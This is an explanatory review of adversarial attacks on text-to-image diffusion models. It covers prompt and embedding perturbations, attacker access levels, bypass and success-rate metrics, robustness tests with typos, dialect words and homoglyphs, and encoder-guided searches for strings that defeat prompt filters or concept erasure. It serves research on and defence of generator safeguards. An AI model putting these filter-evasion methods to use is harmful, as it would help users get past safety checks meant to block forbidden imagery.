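# Black-box adversarial attacks on image generators: text-level and embedding-level perturbations compared

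## How an image generator reads a prompt, and what an attacker can see

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most of the generators that researchers have attacked are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains, with the prompt guiding each step. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes the generator produce something its developer or user did not want. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides these attacks by aim. An untargeted attack only makes the picture depart from the prompt, and five random characters can be enough to do this. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular picture that the generator's safeguards should prevent.

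An attacker can intervene at two points. A text-level perturbation changes the characters, words or sentences of the prompt, so any user can submit one. An embedding-level perturbation changes the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that the generator produces from the prompt, and the changed vectors need not correspond to any text. The order in which a generator processes a prompt determines which of these perturbations a given attacker can use and which filters the attack must pass.

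### From prompt to picture

An example of a prompt is "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", the sample in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, which documents an early version of Stable Diffusion. Most published attacks and defences use this family of models, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' open release and wide use.

A hosted service may first check the text with a prompt filter, before any image generation starts. The filter can be a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes such as "allowed" and "forbidden". The astronaut prompt passes this filter.

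A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. A common word such as "horse" usually has its own number, but a misspelling such as "hrose" probably does not. The tokeniser then breaks the misspelling into fragments and passes their numbers to the rest of the system.

Next, an embedding layer looks up one vector, called the token embedding, for each token number. At this stage, the vector for "horse" is the same whether the prompt is about Mars or a racecourse. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes the same lookup step in vision-language models, which some recent generators use to process prompts.

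The text encoder takes context into account as it turns the token embeddings into the vectors that steer image generation. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that a caption and its picture get similar vectors. The encoder's output for a whole prompt is called the prompt embedding. It has 77 token positions and, in this version of CLIP, 768 numbers per position, so the astronaut prompt becomes a block of 59,136 numbers, which the image model receives instead of the text.

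The image model works on a compressed picture. According to the model card, compression divides height and width by eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. Generation starts with random numbers in that grid. At every step the model predicts the noise, and part of that noise is removed. The prompt embedding enters through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced into this kind of model to let it take text and other inputs. Each region of the picture produces a query vector, and each position of the prompt embedding produces a key and a value. Each region draws most from the values whose keys best match its query.

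A further calculation strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt embedding c and once with an empty one, written ∅, and combines the predictions:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The sample code in the model card sets the guidance scale α to 7.5. At that setting, a perturbation of c that shifts the prediction ε(c) shifts the combined prediction at that step 7.5 times as much.

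After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into pixels. An image filter may then check the picture and withhold it. One reason for such checks, according to the model card, is that the training data contained adult material, and CompVis considers the dataset unfit for product use without additional safety mechanisms. Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself. Concept erasure, for example, alters a model so that a prompt for a given concept produces a picture without it, rather than a refusal.

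### Which encoder turns the prompt into vectors

Stable Diffusion 1.x has a single text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. CompVis kept the encoder's weights fixed while training the image model, so anyone can get an exact copy of it by downloading CLIP. Later generators gradually made this harder, mostly through changes meant to improve picture quality.

*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the technical report on the next large version, lists the changes to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.x replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP ViT-H, an openly trained counterpart that produces 1,024 numbers per position. SDXL runs two encoders side by side, CLIP ViT-L and the larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, and joins their outputs into 2,048 numbers per position. All these models accept a typed prompt, but a vector computed for version 1.5 is the wrong size for the later ones.

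Stable Diffusion 3 added a third encoder, T5-XXL, a language model that Google trained on text alone. According to the developers' paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the two CLIP encoders each produce a pooled vector, a summary of the whole prompt, and together these vectors have 2,048 numbers. The detailed prompt embedding has 154 positions, 77 from the CLIP encoders and 77 from T5, with 4,096 numbers each. *Generative Models* (2026) describes CLIP as contributing a coarse summary of content and style, and T5 the fine detail of the wording. During training, the developers blanked out each encoder's output independently with a probability of 46.4%, so the image model learned to generate images with one or two encoders missing. This is a reason to expect that a perturbation that misleads only one of the three encoders will have less effect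 here than in version 1.5, though the design alone does not prove it.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 keeps the same three encoders (*oboro*, 2025). Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large* page gives a context length of 77 tokens for the CLIP encoders and 77 or 256 for T5. With the 256-token setting, any part of a prompt past the first 77 tokens reaches the image model only through T5.

The evidence for FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is less direct because the company had published no official documentation of its design. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the source code. According to him, T5 supplies one vector per token, for up to 512 tokens, while CLIP supplies a single pooled vector, which the model adds to its information about the current step. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing*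 (2026), which presents an editing method built on FLUX.1, identifies the exact versions as CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL. FLUX.1 thus still uses the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x, but it gets the word-by-word content from T5.

The most recent designs replace CLIP with a full language model to read the prompt. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator whose text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images. The generator places the user's prompt inside a fixed instruction and uses the internal state of the encoder's last layer as the prompt embedding. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announcement describes an image model paired with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the Mistral-3 family.

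To reproduce a prompt embedding, an attacker needs a copy of the encoder and has to use the right layer. With Qwen2.5-VL, the attacker also needs the fixed instruction. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which swapped the text encoder and left the rest of the generator alone, found that the last layer of a language model is a sub-optimal choice. It also describes using the last layer as universal practice in current diffusion models, which is an overstatement because SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 take CLIP's detailed output from the second-to-last layer.

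### What changes, and what the attacker sees

The literature often conflates what an attacker changes with what an attacker can inspect. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, distinguish two levels of knowledge. White-box attackers know the victim model's architecture and parameters, while black-box attackers know nothing of its inner workings and rely on its output. Much of the research concerns attackers who have access to only the text encoder and so fit neither level, which is why four levels of access describe the studies better.

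| What the attacker can see | Changing the text | Changing the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Search for wording with calculations through the whole generator | Insert any vector and trace its effect on the picture |
| The text encoder only | Encoder-guided attack: compute on a copy of the encoder, then submit text | Only if the target accepts vectors in place of text |
| Outputs only | Query-only attack: vary the wording and learn from images or refusals | Only if the target accepts vectors in place of text |
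| Nothing | Transfer attack: prepare the prompt on another system and submit it unadjusted | Only if the target accepts vectors and uses a matching encoder |

Hosted services mostly don't offer the access in the right-hand column. *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on attacks that learn from a generator's outputs alone, describes the ordinary programming interface as one that takes a prompt and returns an image. An attacker using such an interface can't submit a vector to the model, even if they know every weight.

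The rows also need some care, because the access an attacker has while preparing an attack can differ from the access they have while using it. Someone can search for a prompt using all the weights of a surrogate, a public model that stands in for a target outsiders can't inspect, and then type the result into the target. The surrogate and target can be closely related. For example, Black Forest Labs offers FLUX.2 [pro] only as a hosted service, but publishes the weights of FLUX.2 [dev], which derives from the FLUX.2 base model. A [pro] customer sees only the pictures that service returns, but can study the weights of [dev].

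### Three procedures under the name "embedding-level"

Papers use the terms "embedding-level" and "in embedding space" for three kinds of attack that require very different things of the attacker. A harmless example that works for all three is an attacker who wants a prompt about a horse to produce an image of a camel.

Vector injection changes the embeddings directly. The attacker adds to or replaces the numbers in the token embeddings or the finished prompt embedding, then passes the result onward. If c is the prompt embedding for the horse, the image model receives c + δ, where δ is whatever change produces the camel. There may be no sentence whose prompt embedding equals c + δ. The prompt filter has no altered text to check, but the attacker must control the generator's internals, or at least have a way to submit vectors.

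A second procedure searches among vectors and converts the result into tokens. Because vectors vary continuously, the attacker can use gradients, which give the direction in which a small change most improves a chosen score. The conversion loses precision because words are discrete. As an invented example, suppose token embeddings had only two components, with "horse" at (1, 0), "camel" at (0, 1) and "cow" at (0.8, 0.4). The search finds that (0.5, 0.6) makes the model draw a camel. The nearest token to that point is "cow", at a distance of 0.36, against 0.64 for "camel". The converted prompt therefore contains "cow", and the picture may well show a cow. Real vocabularies contain many word fragments, so the conversion can also produce a pseudoword prompt, which contains strings that are not words but that the text encoder maps near the chosen meaning. In either case, the attacker submits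 text, which a prompt filter can examine.

The third procedure never leaves text at all. The attacker writes or generates candidate prompts, runs each through a copy of the text encoder, and keeps the one whose prompt embedding scores best. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for an untargeted attack by Zhuang and colleagues from 2023:

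minimise cos(E(x′), E(x))

Here E is the CLIP text encoder, x is the original prompt, and x′ is the same prompt with five extra characters. The attack looks for the five characters that turn the embedding furthest from E(x). To target the camel, it would instead maximise the similarity between E(x′) and the embedding of "a camel". In both cases, the attack uses the embeddings only to rank candidate strings.

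Vector injection is the only one of the three attacks that never produces a text prompt. The other two are encoder-guided attacks, in which the attacker needs a copy of an encoder to find the prompt but can then simply type it in. Results from injection therefore show how the image model responds to vectors, including vectors no prompt would produce, but they cannot by themselves show what a user of a hosted service could achieve.

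### The dispute over "black-box"

Dang and colleagues argue that several earlier attacks called "black-box" do not fit the term because they compute on CLIP. When the target is Stable Diffusion, CLIP is part of the target, so the attacker is using the model's internals and the attack is not strictly black-box. When the target uses another encoder, the attacker has prepared the attack on a different system, which makes it a transfer attack. Dang and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attacks that use only prompts and returned images, as their own method does when it estimates from those images which words to swap.

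The looser usage is reasonable for judging how practical an attack is. CLIP is public, and Stable Diffusion's model card names it as the encoder. An attacker can download it without a leak, special permission or access to the operator's servers, and looks to the operator like any other customer. In this sense, "black-box" describes the access that a target grants, whereas in the stricter sense it describes the information that an attacker holds. The stricter sense matters more for comparing attacks, so Dang and colleagues' usage is better for that purpose. They attribute the stronger results of Ring-A-Bell, a CLIP-based attack, in some of their tests to its knowledge of the text encoder. A table that lists both methods as "black-box" doesn't show that advantage.

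Papers disagree about whether the five-character attack is black-box. Zhang and colleagues' survey classifies it as white-box, while Dang and colleagues list it among the black-box attacks and then question the term. This may be partly because they discuss different variants. Both variants require access to the encoder. The survey describes a gradient search, which needs the encoder's weights. Dang and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which mutates candidates and keeps the best, and needs only the encoder's output.

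Models with mixed encoders fit neither of the two cases in *DiffZOO*. An attacker with CLIP ViT-L has the entire text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of two encoders in SDXL, one of three in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the source of a single summary vector in FLUX.1. Calling all of these white-box, or all of them transfer, would hide these differences, so it is more useful to state which components the attacker had and which of them the target shares.

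A test can follow a strict procedure and still be unrealistic in some respects. *DiffZOO* tested "online services" with 20 prompts for each of two concepts. Because the services limited queries and sometimes refused to answer, Dang and colleagues ran these tests on open-source historical versions of the Stability AI and DALL·E 2 models. The attack saw only images, but the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against the services' own filters.

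### Bypass rate and attack success rate

Papers measure attacks on filters in two main ways. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that a filter lets through, whatever the resulting image shows. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass the filters and also yield the image the attacker intended. The bypass rate can be much higher than the attack success rate, because the changes that get a prompt past a filter may also destroy its meaning for the text encoder.

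Imagine a service that forbids pictures of horses and an attacker who submits 100 altered prompts. All counts here are invented.

| Stage | Prompts or images remaining |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 |
| Passed the prompt filter | 90 |
| Image model drew a horse | 12 |
| Horse picture also passed the image filter | 5 |

The bypass rate of the prompt filter is 90%, and the attack success rate is 5%. The other 78 prompts that passed the filter produced meadows, furniture or unrecognizable images. If the image filter stopped only the seven horses, the service returned 83 pictures, and a paper could truthfully report that 83% of prompts passed both filters. Dividing the five successes by the 90 prompts that passed the prompt filter, instead of by all 100, would raise the success rate to 5.6%. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly when a filter blocks most prompts.

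Two attack success rates are comparable only if success was judged the same way. Dang and colleagues used automatic classifiers to decide whether an image showed the forbidden concept. For one concept, they raised the required score from 0.5, the threshold used in earlier work, to 0.95 because the lower threshold gave too many false positives. The same images would have given a higher success rate at 0.5.

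The number of tries matters at least as much. The search in *DiffZOO* stops as soon as one candidate works, which is a reasonable way to test whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds, but doesn't measure how often a single prompt works. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, eight tries would succeed at least once about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of permitted queries.

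Neither measure applies unchanged to every kind of study. If a generator uses concept erasure and has no filter, there is nothing to bypass, so only the success rate applies. In an untargeted attack, success means that the picture no longer shows the prompt's subject, so a high success rate suggests that the generator is fragile but doesn't measure its safeguards.

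## Robustness tests with small changes to the wording

A robustness test changes a prompt by a fixed rule or at random, without using a model to choose the change, and then measures the effect on the picture. The altered prompts resemble what people type by accident, so the tests show how fragile a generator is even without a deliberate attack.

Researchers sort the changes into three levels. At the character level, letters change inside a word, so "a red ball on green grass" becomes "a rde ball on green grass". At the word level, one word replaces another with the same meaning, so "a squid on a counter" becomes "a sotong on a counter" ("sotong" is Singaporean English for squid). At the sentence level, the arrangement of the words changes, so "a cat and a dog on a sofa" becomes "a dog and a cat on a sofa".

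A changed picture counts as a failure only if the reworded prompt still means the same thing. Zhang and colleagues note that some published attacks change the prompt's key words so much that it is unclear whether the picture should have stayed the same. To avoid this problem, *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022), which applied 16 kinds of text change, discarded any text if repeated attempts produced no version close enough in meaning to the original.

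### Typing errors, look-alikes and sound-alikes

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of character-level change on Stable Diffusion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*. Typing errors were made with seven operations, such as deleting, repeating or swapping letters. Look-alike changes replaced a character with one of similar shape, as in "0n" for "on". Sound-alike changes roughly kept the pronunciation, as in "read" for "red".

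The edits are ordinary, but an algorithm selects them by their effect on the pictures. It first deletes each word of the prompt in turn and compares the resulting pictures with the originals to find the words that matter most. It makes five random edits to the most important word and keeps the one that changes the pictures most. If the difference is still below a threshold, it moves on to the next word. Because a generator produces a different picture from each random start, the algorithm compares sets of pictures, typically 15 per prompt. The main experiment is therefore a query-only attack restricted to plausible mistakes, which is a harder test than ordinary typing errors would be.

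Gao and colleagues ran the attack on 100 prompts from each of four collections. Three people rated how well the pictures generated before and after the edits matched the original prompt, and a drop of more than one point counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for the version of the attack that used a t-test to compare pictures, and the average number of single-character edits per prompt.

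| Source of prompts | Typing errors | Look-alikes | Sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 84.3% (2.9 edits) | 84.7% (2.3) | 86.2% (5.4) |
| DiffusionDB, a collection of image prompts | 76.6% (2.3) | 76.6% (1.8) | 75.5% (5.0) |
| LAION-COCO, machine-written captions | 80.2% (2.1) | 81.9% (1.9) | 79.3% (5.0) |
| SBU, a collection of image captions | 84.3% (3.0) | 85.4% (2.4) | 85.4% (5.9) |

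A second version, which used a different measure of the difference between pictures, succeeded in 70.1% to 84.4% of cases. It needed fewer than two edits per prompt on average for typing errors and look-alikes.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. Gao and colleagues removed from the count every prompt whose rating improved by more than one point after the change. If the attack succeeds on 75 of 100 prompts and five are removed, the rate becomes 75 out of 95, or 78.9%, instead of 75%. Ratings also vary by chance, and the experiment had no control in which people rated two batches of pictures from the same unaltered prompt.

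### What random errors do, and what a search adds

In the same paper, Gao and colleagues compared searches with random edits, which are closer to ordinary typing. They altered a growing share of the words in 100 prompts and tracked the CLIP score, the similarity that CLIP computes between the pictures and the original prompt. On the ChatGPT prompts, when fewer than half of the words were changed, the better searches lowered the score more than twice as fast as random typing errors or look-alike characters did. On the SBU captions, even random edits to every word lowered the score less than the searches did. The researchers also edited important words by hand, and many of those prompts still produced correct pictures.

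The paper has no human ratings for random edits, so we can't infer from the figures of 70% to 86% how often a user's own typo spoils a picture. The real rate is very likely lower.

Random tests have the opposite weakness. They estimate how often an ordinary change does harm, but they can easily miss the most harmful one. If one misspelling in a thousand turns a horse into a camel, a test with 100 random misspellings would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). An attacker needs to find it only once, and with a copy of the text encoder can check many candidates without generating an image. *ProTIP* (2024) distinguishes earlier studies, which looked for the most damaging change, from its own approach, which verifies with statistical guarantees how robust a generator is to random changes. A generator can do well on *ProTIP*'s measure and still be vulnerable to a deliberately chosen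 change.

The problem persists in later character-level tests, though these are less thorough. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) applied 23 kinds of text corruption to 1,000 captions. It selected difficult captions based only on how badly the text degraded, and these were also harder for the generators than randomly chosen ones. The gap was narrower for IF, Kandinsky 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, so robustness varies between generators.

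*Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, lists misspellings among the failures of both its starting model and the tuned versions. Its evidence is example pictures, which show that the failure still occurs but not how often. *Imag-Eval* (2026) measures a different task, in which the prompt asks for misspelled lettering inside the picture and the generator has to reproduce the error. In 30% of the failures it examined, generators wrote a different misspelling from the one requested. This result concerns the ability to draw letters and is little evidence of whether a prompt containing "hrose" would still produce a horse.

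### Replacing one word

Word-level tests need more care because few synonyms are exact, which is why Gao and colleagues left these tests out. When they tried standard word-replacement attacks from language research, "a red ball" became "a red field", so a picture of a field would be correct.

Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, avoided this problem by using dialect words. They replaced one word of Standard American English with its equivalent in another variety, and kept a pair of prompts only if two speakers of the dialect independently confirmed that the meaning was the same and the new wording unambiguous. This check removed 35.9% of the prompts and left about 4,200. The researchers then measured how well the pictures from each prompt matched the standard wording, and reported the dialect prompt's loss as a percentage of the standard prompt's score.

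The losses below come from human ratings of 5% of the outputs. Short prompts had about six words or fewer, and longer ones had about nine or more.

| Generator | Loss, short prompts | Loss, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29.8% | 16.6% |
| SDXL | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 36.4% | 23.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 26.6% | 12.2% |
| gpt-image-1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 22.2% | 9.0% |

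Extra context helps every generator, since "a large sotong in an aquarium" gives more clues than "a sotong on a counter". Newer text encoders did not remove the weakness. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which both add T5 to CLIP, lost slightly more than Stable Diffusion 1.5. They may not understand dialect any less well, because the loss is relative and a generator that draws the standard word better has more to lose. The result is also consistent with the expectation that several encoders protect against a change that misleads only one of them, since a rare word can be unfamiliar to all of them.

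The main factor seems to be how often a word appears in the training data. On short prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an automatic score that closely tracked the human ratings fell by 8.7% for British words and by 42.2% for Indian English ones. Zhou and colleagues report that the losses correlate with word frequency. When they retrained only the model's text encoder, its average score on dialect prompts rose from 57.8 to 77.7, almost level with the 77.9 for standard English. Evidently, the image model could already draw the objects, and the low scores came from the vectors it received from the original encoder.

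*DialectGen* also shows that the size of the drop depends on how it is measured. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on short prompts, human ratings fell by 29.8%, but the CLIP score fell by only 10.3%. The random-edit comparison by Gao and colleagues and the robustness tests of image generators in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) both rely on CLIP scores, so they can understate a loss that people would notice.

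### Rearranging the sentence

At the sentence level, *MetaLogic* (2025) compared pictures that FLUX.1 [dev] and DALL-E 3 generated from prompts that differ in grammar but are logically equivalent. Swapping the order of two items, such as a cat and a dog, led to mismatched pictures in 54% of cases. The rate was 86% for the distributive law, which turns "a cup and either a spoon or a fork" into "either a cup and a spoon, or a cup and a fork". The mismatches included missing objects, duplicates, shifted positions and unexpected lettering.

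Two mismatched pictures can both be correct, though, as when a prompt contains "or" and a generator draws a spoon the first time and a fork the second. This may partly explain why the mismatch rate was 62% for prompts with "or" and 45% for those with "and". Positions can also shift between two pictures of the same prompt. The rates are best read as a measure of inconsistency, and the generators probably misunderstood a smaller share of the prompts. Missing and duplicated objects are more clearly errors, and they occurred in generators much newer than the one Gao and colleagues studied.

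### How a text encoder gives meaning to a non-word

A misspelling can still produce the right picture, or a specific wrong one, because of how the tokeniser splits text. CLIP's tokeniser uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. As a result, common words stay whole and misspellings are split into fragments. Any string can be built from pieces in the vocabulary, so even gibberish gets a prompt embedding, which the image model uses to generate a picture.

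If a tokeniser splits the typo "hrose" into "h" and "rose", the text encoder receives the token for a flower, although the user meant "horse". The rest of the prompt or training on captions with similar misspellings may correct this. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that read text as image patches, notes that typos can change how models split and represent familiar words.

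Word fragments get their meaning from CLIP's training on 400 million captioned pictures. If a fragment occurs mostly in captions of birds, it can pull the prompt embedding towards birds, even inside a made-up string. Millière (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* by joining parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", for which DALL-E 2 drew birds. Cutting the words at arbitrary points worked just as well as cutting them where the tokeniser does, so intact tokens cannot fully explain the effect.

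The general look of a word also matters. Millière found that the invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced images of a German or Austrian village, and that invented Latin species names produced images of living things. These strings need not contain any meaningful part of a real word. The encoder has apparently learned which letter combinations are typical of a language or a field. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) found a similar effect for shapes in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people tend to match "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a rounded one. Scores computed from the models' embeddings mostly separated invented words of these two types.

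Replacing a single character in a prompt can change the images a generator produces. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek capital alpha, which looks identical to a Latin A. DALL-E 2 then generated cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the images resembled Athens. The two letters have different codes in Unicode, the standard for digital text, so the tokeniser treats them as different characters.

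Struppek and colleagues added a non-Latin character to 30 short prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, such as "A small town", and kept the random seed fixed. They checked whether the images became more similar to a description that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". Characters from all five tested scripts had an effect, and the Greek one mainly influenced buildings. The character stood alone like an extra adjective, which is a larger change than swapping a letter inside a word. The effect can fade as prompts become more complex.

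The text encoder is again the likely source. In CLIP's embeddings, characters from each of the five scripts had a statistically significant association with words for the matching culture. A CLIP version trained on about a hundred languages had no significant association for any of the scripts. In mostly English training data, Greek letters probably appear chiefly alongside Greek subjects, whereas multilingual data also includes them in captions about other subjects. The comparison between the two encoders covers only their embeddings, so it doesn't establish what a generator built on the multilingual one would draw. Retraining the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat look-alikes as their Latin counterparts provides stronger evidence, because it removed almost all of the effect on the images.

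### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

Subword pieces also offer an explanation for the widely discussed claim that DALL-E 2 seemed to have developed its own vocabulary. Daras and Dimakis (2022) made this claim in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. They asked the generator for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and got a picture containing gibberish lettering. When they typed the gibberish back in as new prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.

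Daras and Dimakis reported that a longer string supposedly meaning bugs produced bugs or pests in only about half of the pictures, and mostly other animals in the rest. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was more reliable, but in some drawing styles it produced flying insects. Much of the gibberish produced random pictures, and finding strings that worked took a lot of experimentation. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the strings work because CLIP happens to place them close to real words.

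Critics mostly disputed the link between the lettering and the meaning. Bach (2022) accepted in a Twitter thread that the string produces images of birds, but called its connection to the generator's lettering spurious because DALL-E 2 assembles letter shapes without consistent spelling, so each attempt gives different "secret words". Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst quoted in Analytics India Magazine, thought random chance was the best explanation. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* considered a secret language unlikely and preferred to call it a vocabulary, but warned that even this was uncertain.

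Millière's more specific explanation is that "Apoploe" may produce images of birds at least partly because it contains fragments of bird names. CLIP's tokeniser begins *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families, with pieces it also finds in "Apoploe". This explanation fits the evidence better than a private language does, but nobody confirmed it by, for instance, replacing those fragments and counting how many images still showed birds.

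The objections do not undermine the narrower finding that some strings that mean nothing to people reliably produce a particular subject. To test the claim about a vocabulary, researchers would need to enter every piece of lettering from a large set of generated pictures as a prompt and compare the matches with those from random strings. Daras and Dimakis instead selected the strings that worked, and because a generator always draws something, some matches will occur by chance.

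## Experiments with access to the text encoder

Random misspellings can easily miss the most damaging change. With a copy of the text encoder, an attacker can search for that change by measuring how far each candidate moves the prompt embedding. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, tested a simple form of this search on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using its CLIP encoder but not its image model. "Query-free" means that the search sends no prompts to the generator.

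### How the query-free attack works

The attacker starts from a clean prompt x, such as "A black bicycle against a brick wall", and may add one string of up to five characters. The untargeted form of the attack has four steps:

1. Compute E(x), the embedding of the clean prompt.
2. Add a candidate string to get the changed prompt x′, and compute E(x′).
3. Compare the two embeddings by cosine similarity, and keep looking for strings that lower it.
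4. When the search ends, submit the prompt with the lowest similarity to the generator.

The search therefore minimises cos(E(x), E(x′)), the objective given earlier. Suppose embeddings had only two components and the clean prompt's embedding were (0.8, 0.6). One candidate string moves it to (0.6, 0.8) and another to (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their components. For (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and for (0, 1) it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. The attacker chooses the second string because its cosine is lower.

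Whether this spoils the picture depends on how the image model uses the two components. If the first controls the bicycle and the second the wall, the vector (0, 1) gives a wall without a bicycle. But (0.96, −0.28) also has a cosine of 0.60 with the clean embedding, and its bicycle component is larger than the clean one, so the picture would still show a bicycle, perhaps without the wall. Cosine similarity measures how far the embedding has turned, but not in which direction. A real image model may also respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, and one can't tell which from the encoder alone.

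The search needs no images because the image model receives the prompt only as an embedding. With the same random start, changing the text can alter the picture only by changing the embedding. Encoding a candidate takes a single pass, whereas generating a picture also takes many denoising steps. Zhuang and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack that needed 10,000 generator queries to find one adversarial prompt. Their genetic search scores about 1,000 candidates, all on the encoder. However, it can't detect when its best string leaves the picture unchanged.

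### Greedy, genetic and gradient-based search

The 95 printable characters of basic English text form about 7.7 billion five-character strings, too many to try one by one, so Zhuang and colleagues compared three faster search methods. Greedy search picks the five characters that lower the similarity most. The genetic algorithm evolves a population of 20 strings over 50 generations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the choice of an added token as a continuous quantity and uses the encoder's gradients to adjust it for 100 steps.

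The test used 20 simple prompts written by ChatGPT, with ten images per prompt. The table gives average CLIP scores, which measure how closely an image matches a text, so lower scores mean a more effective attack. The untargeted columns compare the images with the original prompt, while the targeted columns compare them only with the object the attacker wanted to remove.

| Search | Untargeted score | Drop | Targeted score | Drop |
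|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.277 | – | 0.229 | – |
| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.006 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Greedy | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.204 | 0.025 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.051 | 0.189 | 0.040 |
| Genetic | 0.203 | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0.043 |

Random characters had little effect on average, though they can spoil a picture. The genetic algorithm lowered the untargeted score about twelve times as much. It also beat PGD, although it needs less access to the encoder. Greedy search may have done worst because the effect of one character depends on its neighbours, which determine how the tokeniser splits the string. In the targeted test, the genetic algorithm and PGD differed by 0.003, which is too small a gap to rank them with only 20 prompts.

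The strings' effects are hard to explain. For the bicycle prompt, the genetic algorithm found a string beginning with "E", and some of the pictures showed robots. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into the title of the film *WALL-E*. They tested this by adding "E" or "WALLE" to the prompt, or by changing "wall" to "wall-E". The scores stayed between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the clean prompt's 0.293, whereas the full string had lowered the score to 0.217. The film title therefore can't explain most of the drop.

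### Removing one object

Zhuang and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack that removes a chosen object and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. To remove the young man from "A snake and a young man", they first looked for the dimensions of the embedding that respond to that phrase. They had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending with "and a young man", then deleted this phrase from each. Subtracting the embedding of each shortened sentence from that of the full one gave the difference vectors d₁ to d₁₀.

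They kept dimension j if

|sign(d₁ⱼ) + … + sign(d₁₀ⱼ)| > 9

Zhuang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but it is much stricter. A sum of ten signs can exceed 9 only if all ten are the same. If the signs were random, a dimension would pass about once in 512 times. The result is a mask I, with a 1 for each dimension they kept and a 0 for every other. The search then solves:

minimise over x′: cos(E(x) ⊙ I, E(x′) ⊙ I)

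The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors component by component. In an invented example, the clean embedding is (2, 1, 2, 1), where the first two components represent the young man and the last two represent the snake. Candidate A has the embedding (2, 1, −1, 2) and candidate B has (−1, 2, 2, 1). Both have a cosine of 0.5 with the clean embedding, so the untargeted attack can't distinguish them. On the first two components alone, the cosine is 1 for A and 0 for B. The masked search therefore chooses B, which changes the part for the young man and preserves the part for the snake.

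The mask makes such a result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It ignores the other dimensions rather than holding them fixed, so a string that removes both the man and the snake could score just as well. The CLIP scores in the targeted test measure only the removed object. Zhuang and colleagues offer example images as evidence that the rest of the picture survives.

### When the embedding moves and the picture does not

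In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) reran the three searches on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a much larger scale, with 50,000 images per evaluation. Their short prompts were "A photo of" followed by one of 1,000 objects, and their long prompts were detailed descriptions written by ChatGPT. They also tested their own attack, which uses the same cosine objective but can alter three characters anywhere in the prompt and add three more at the end.

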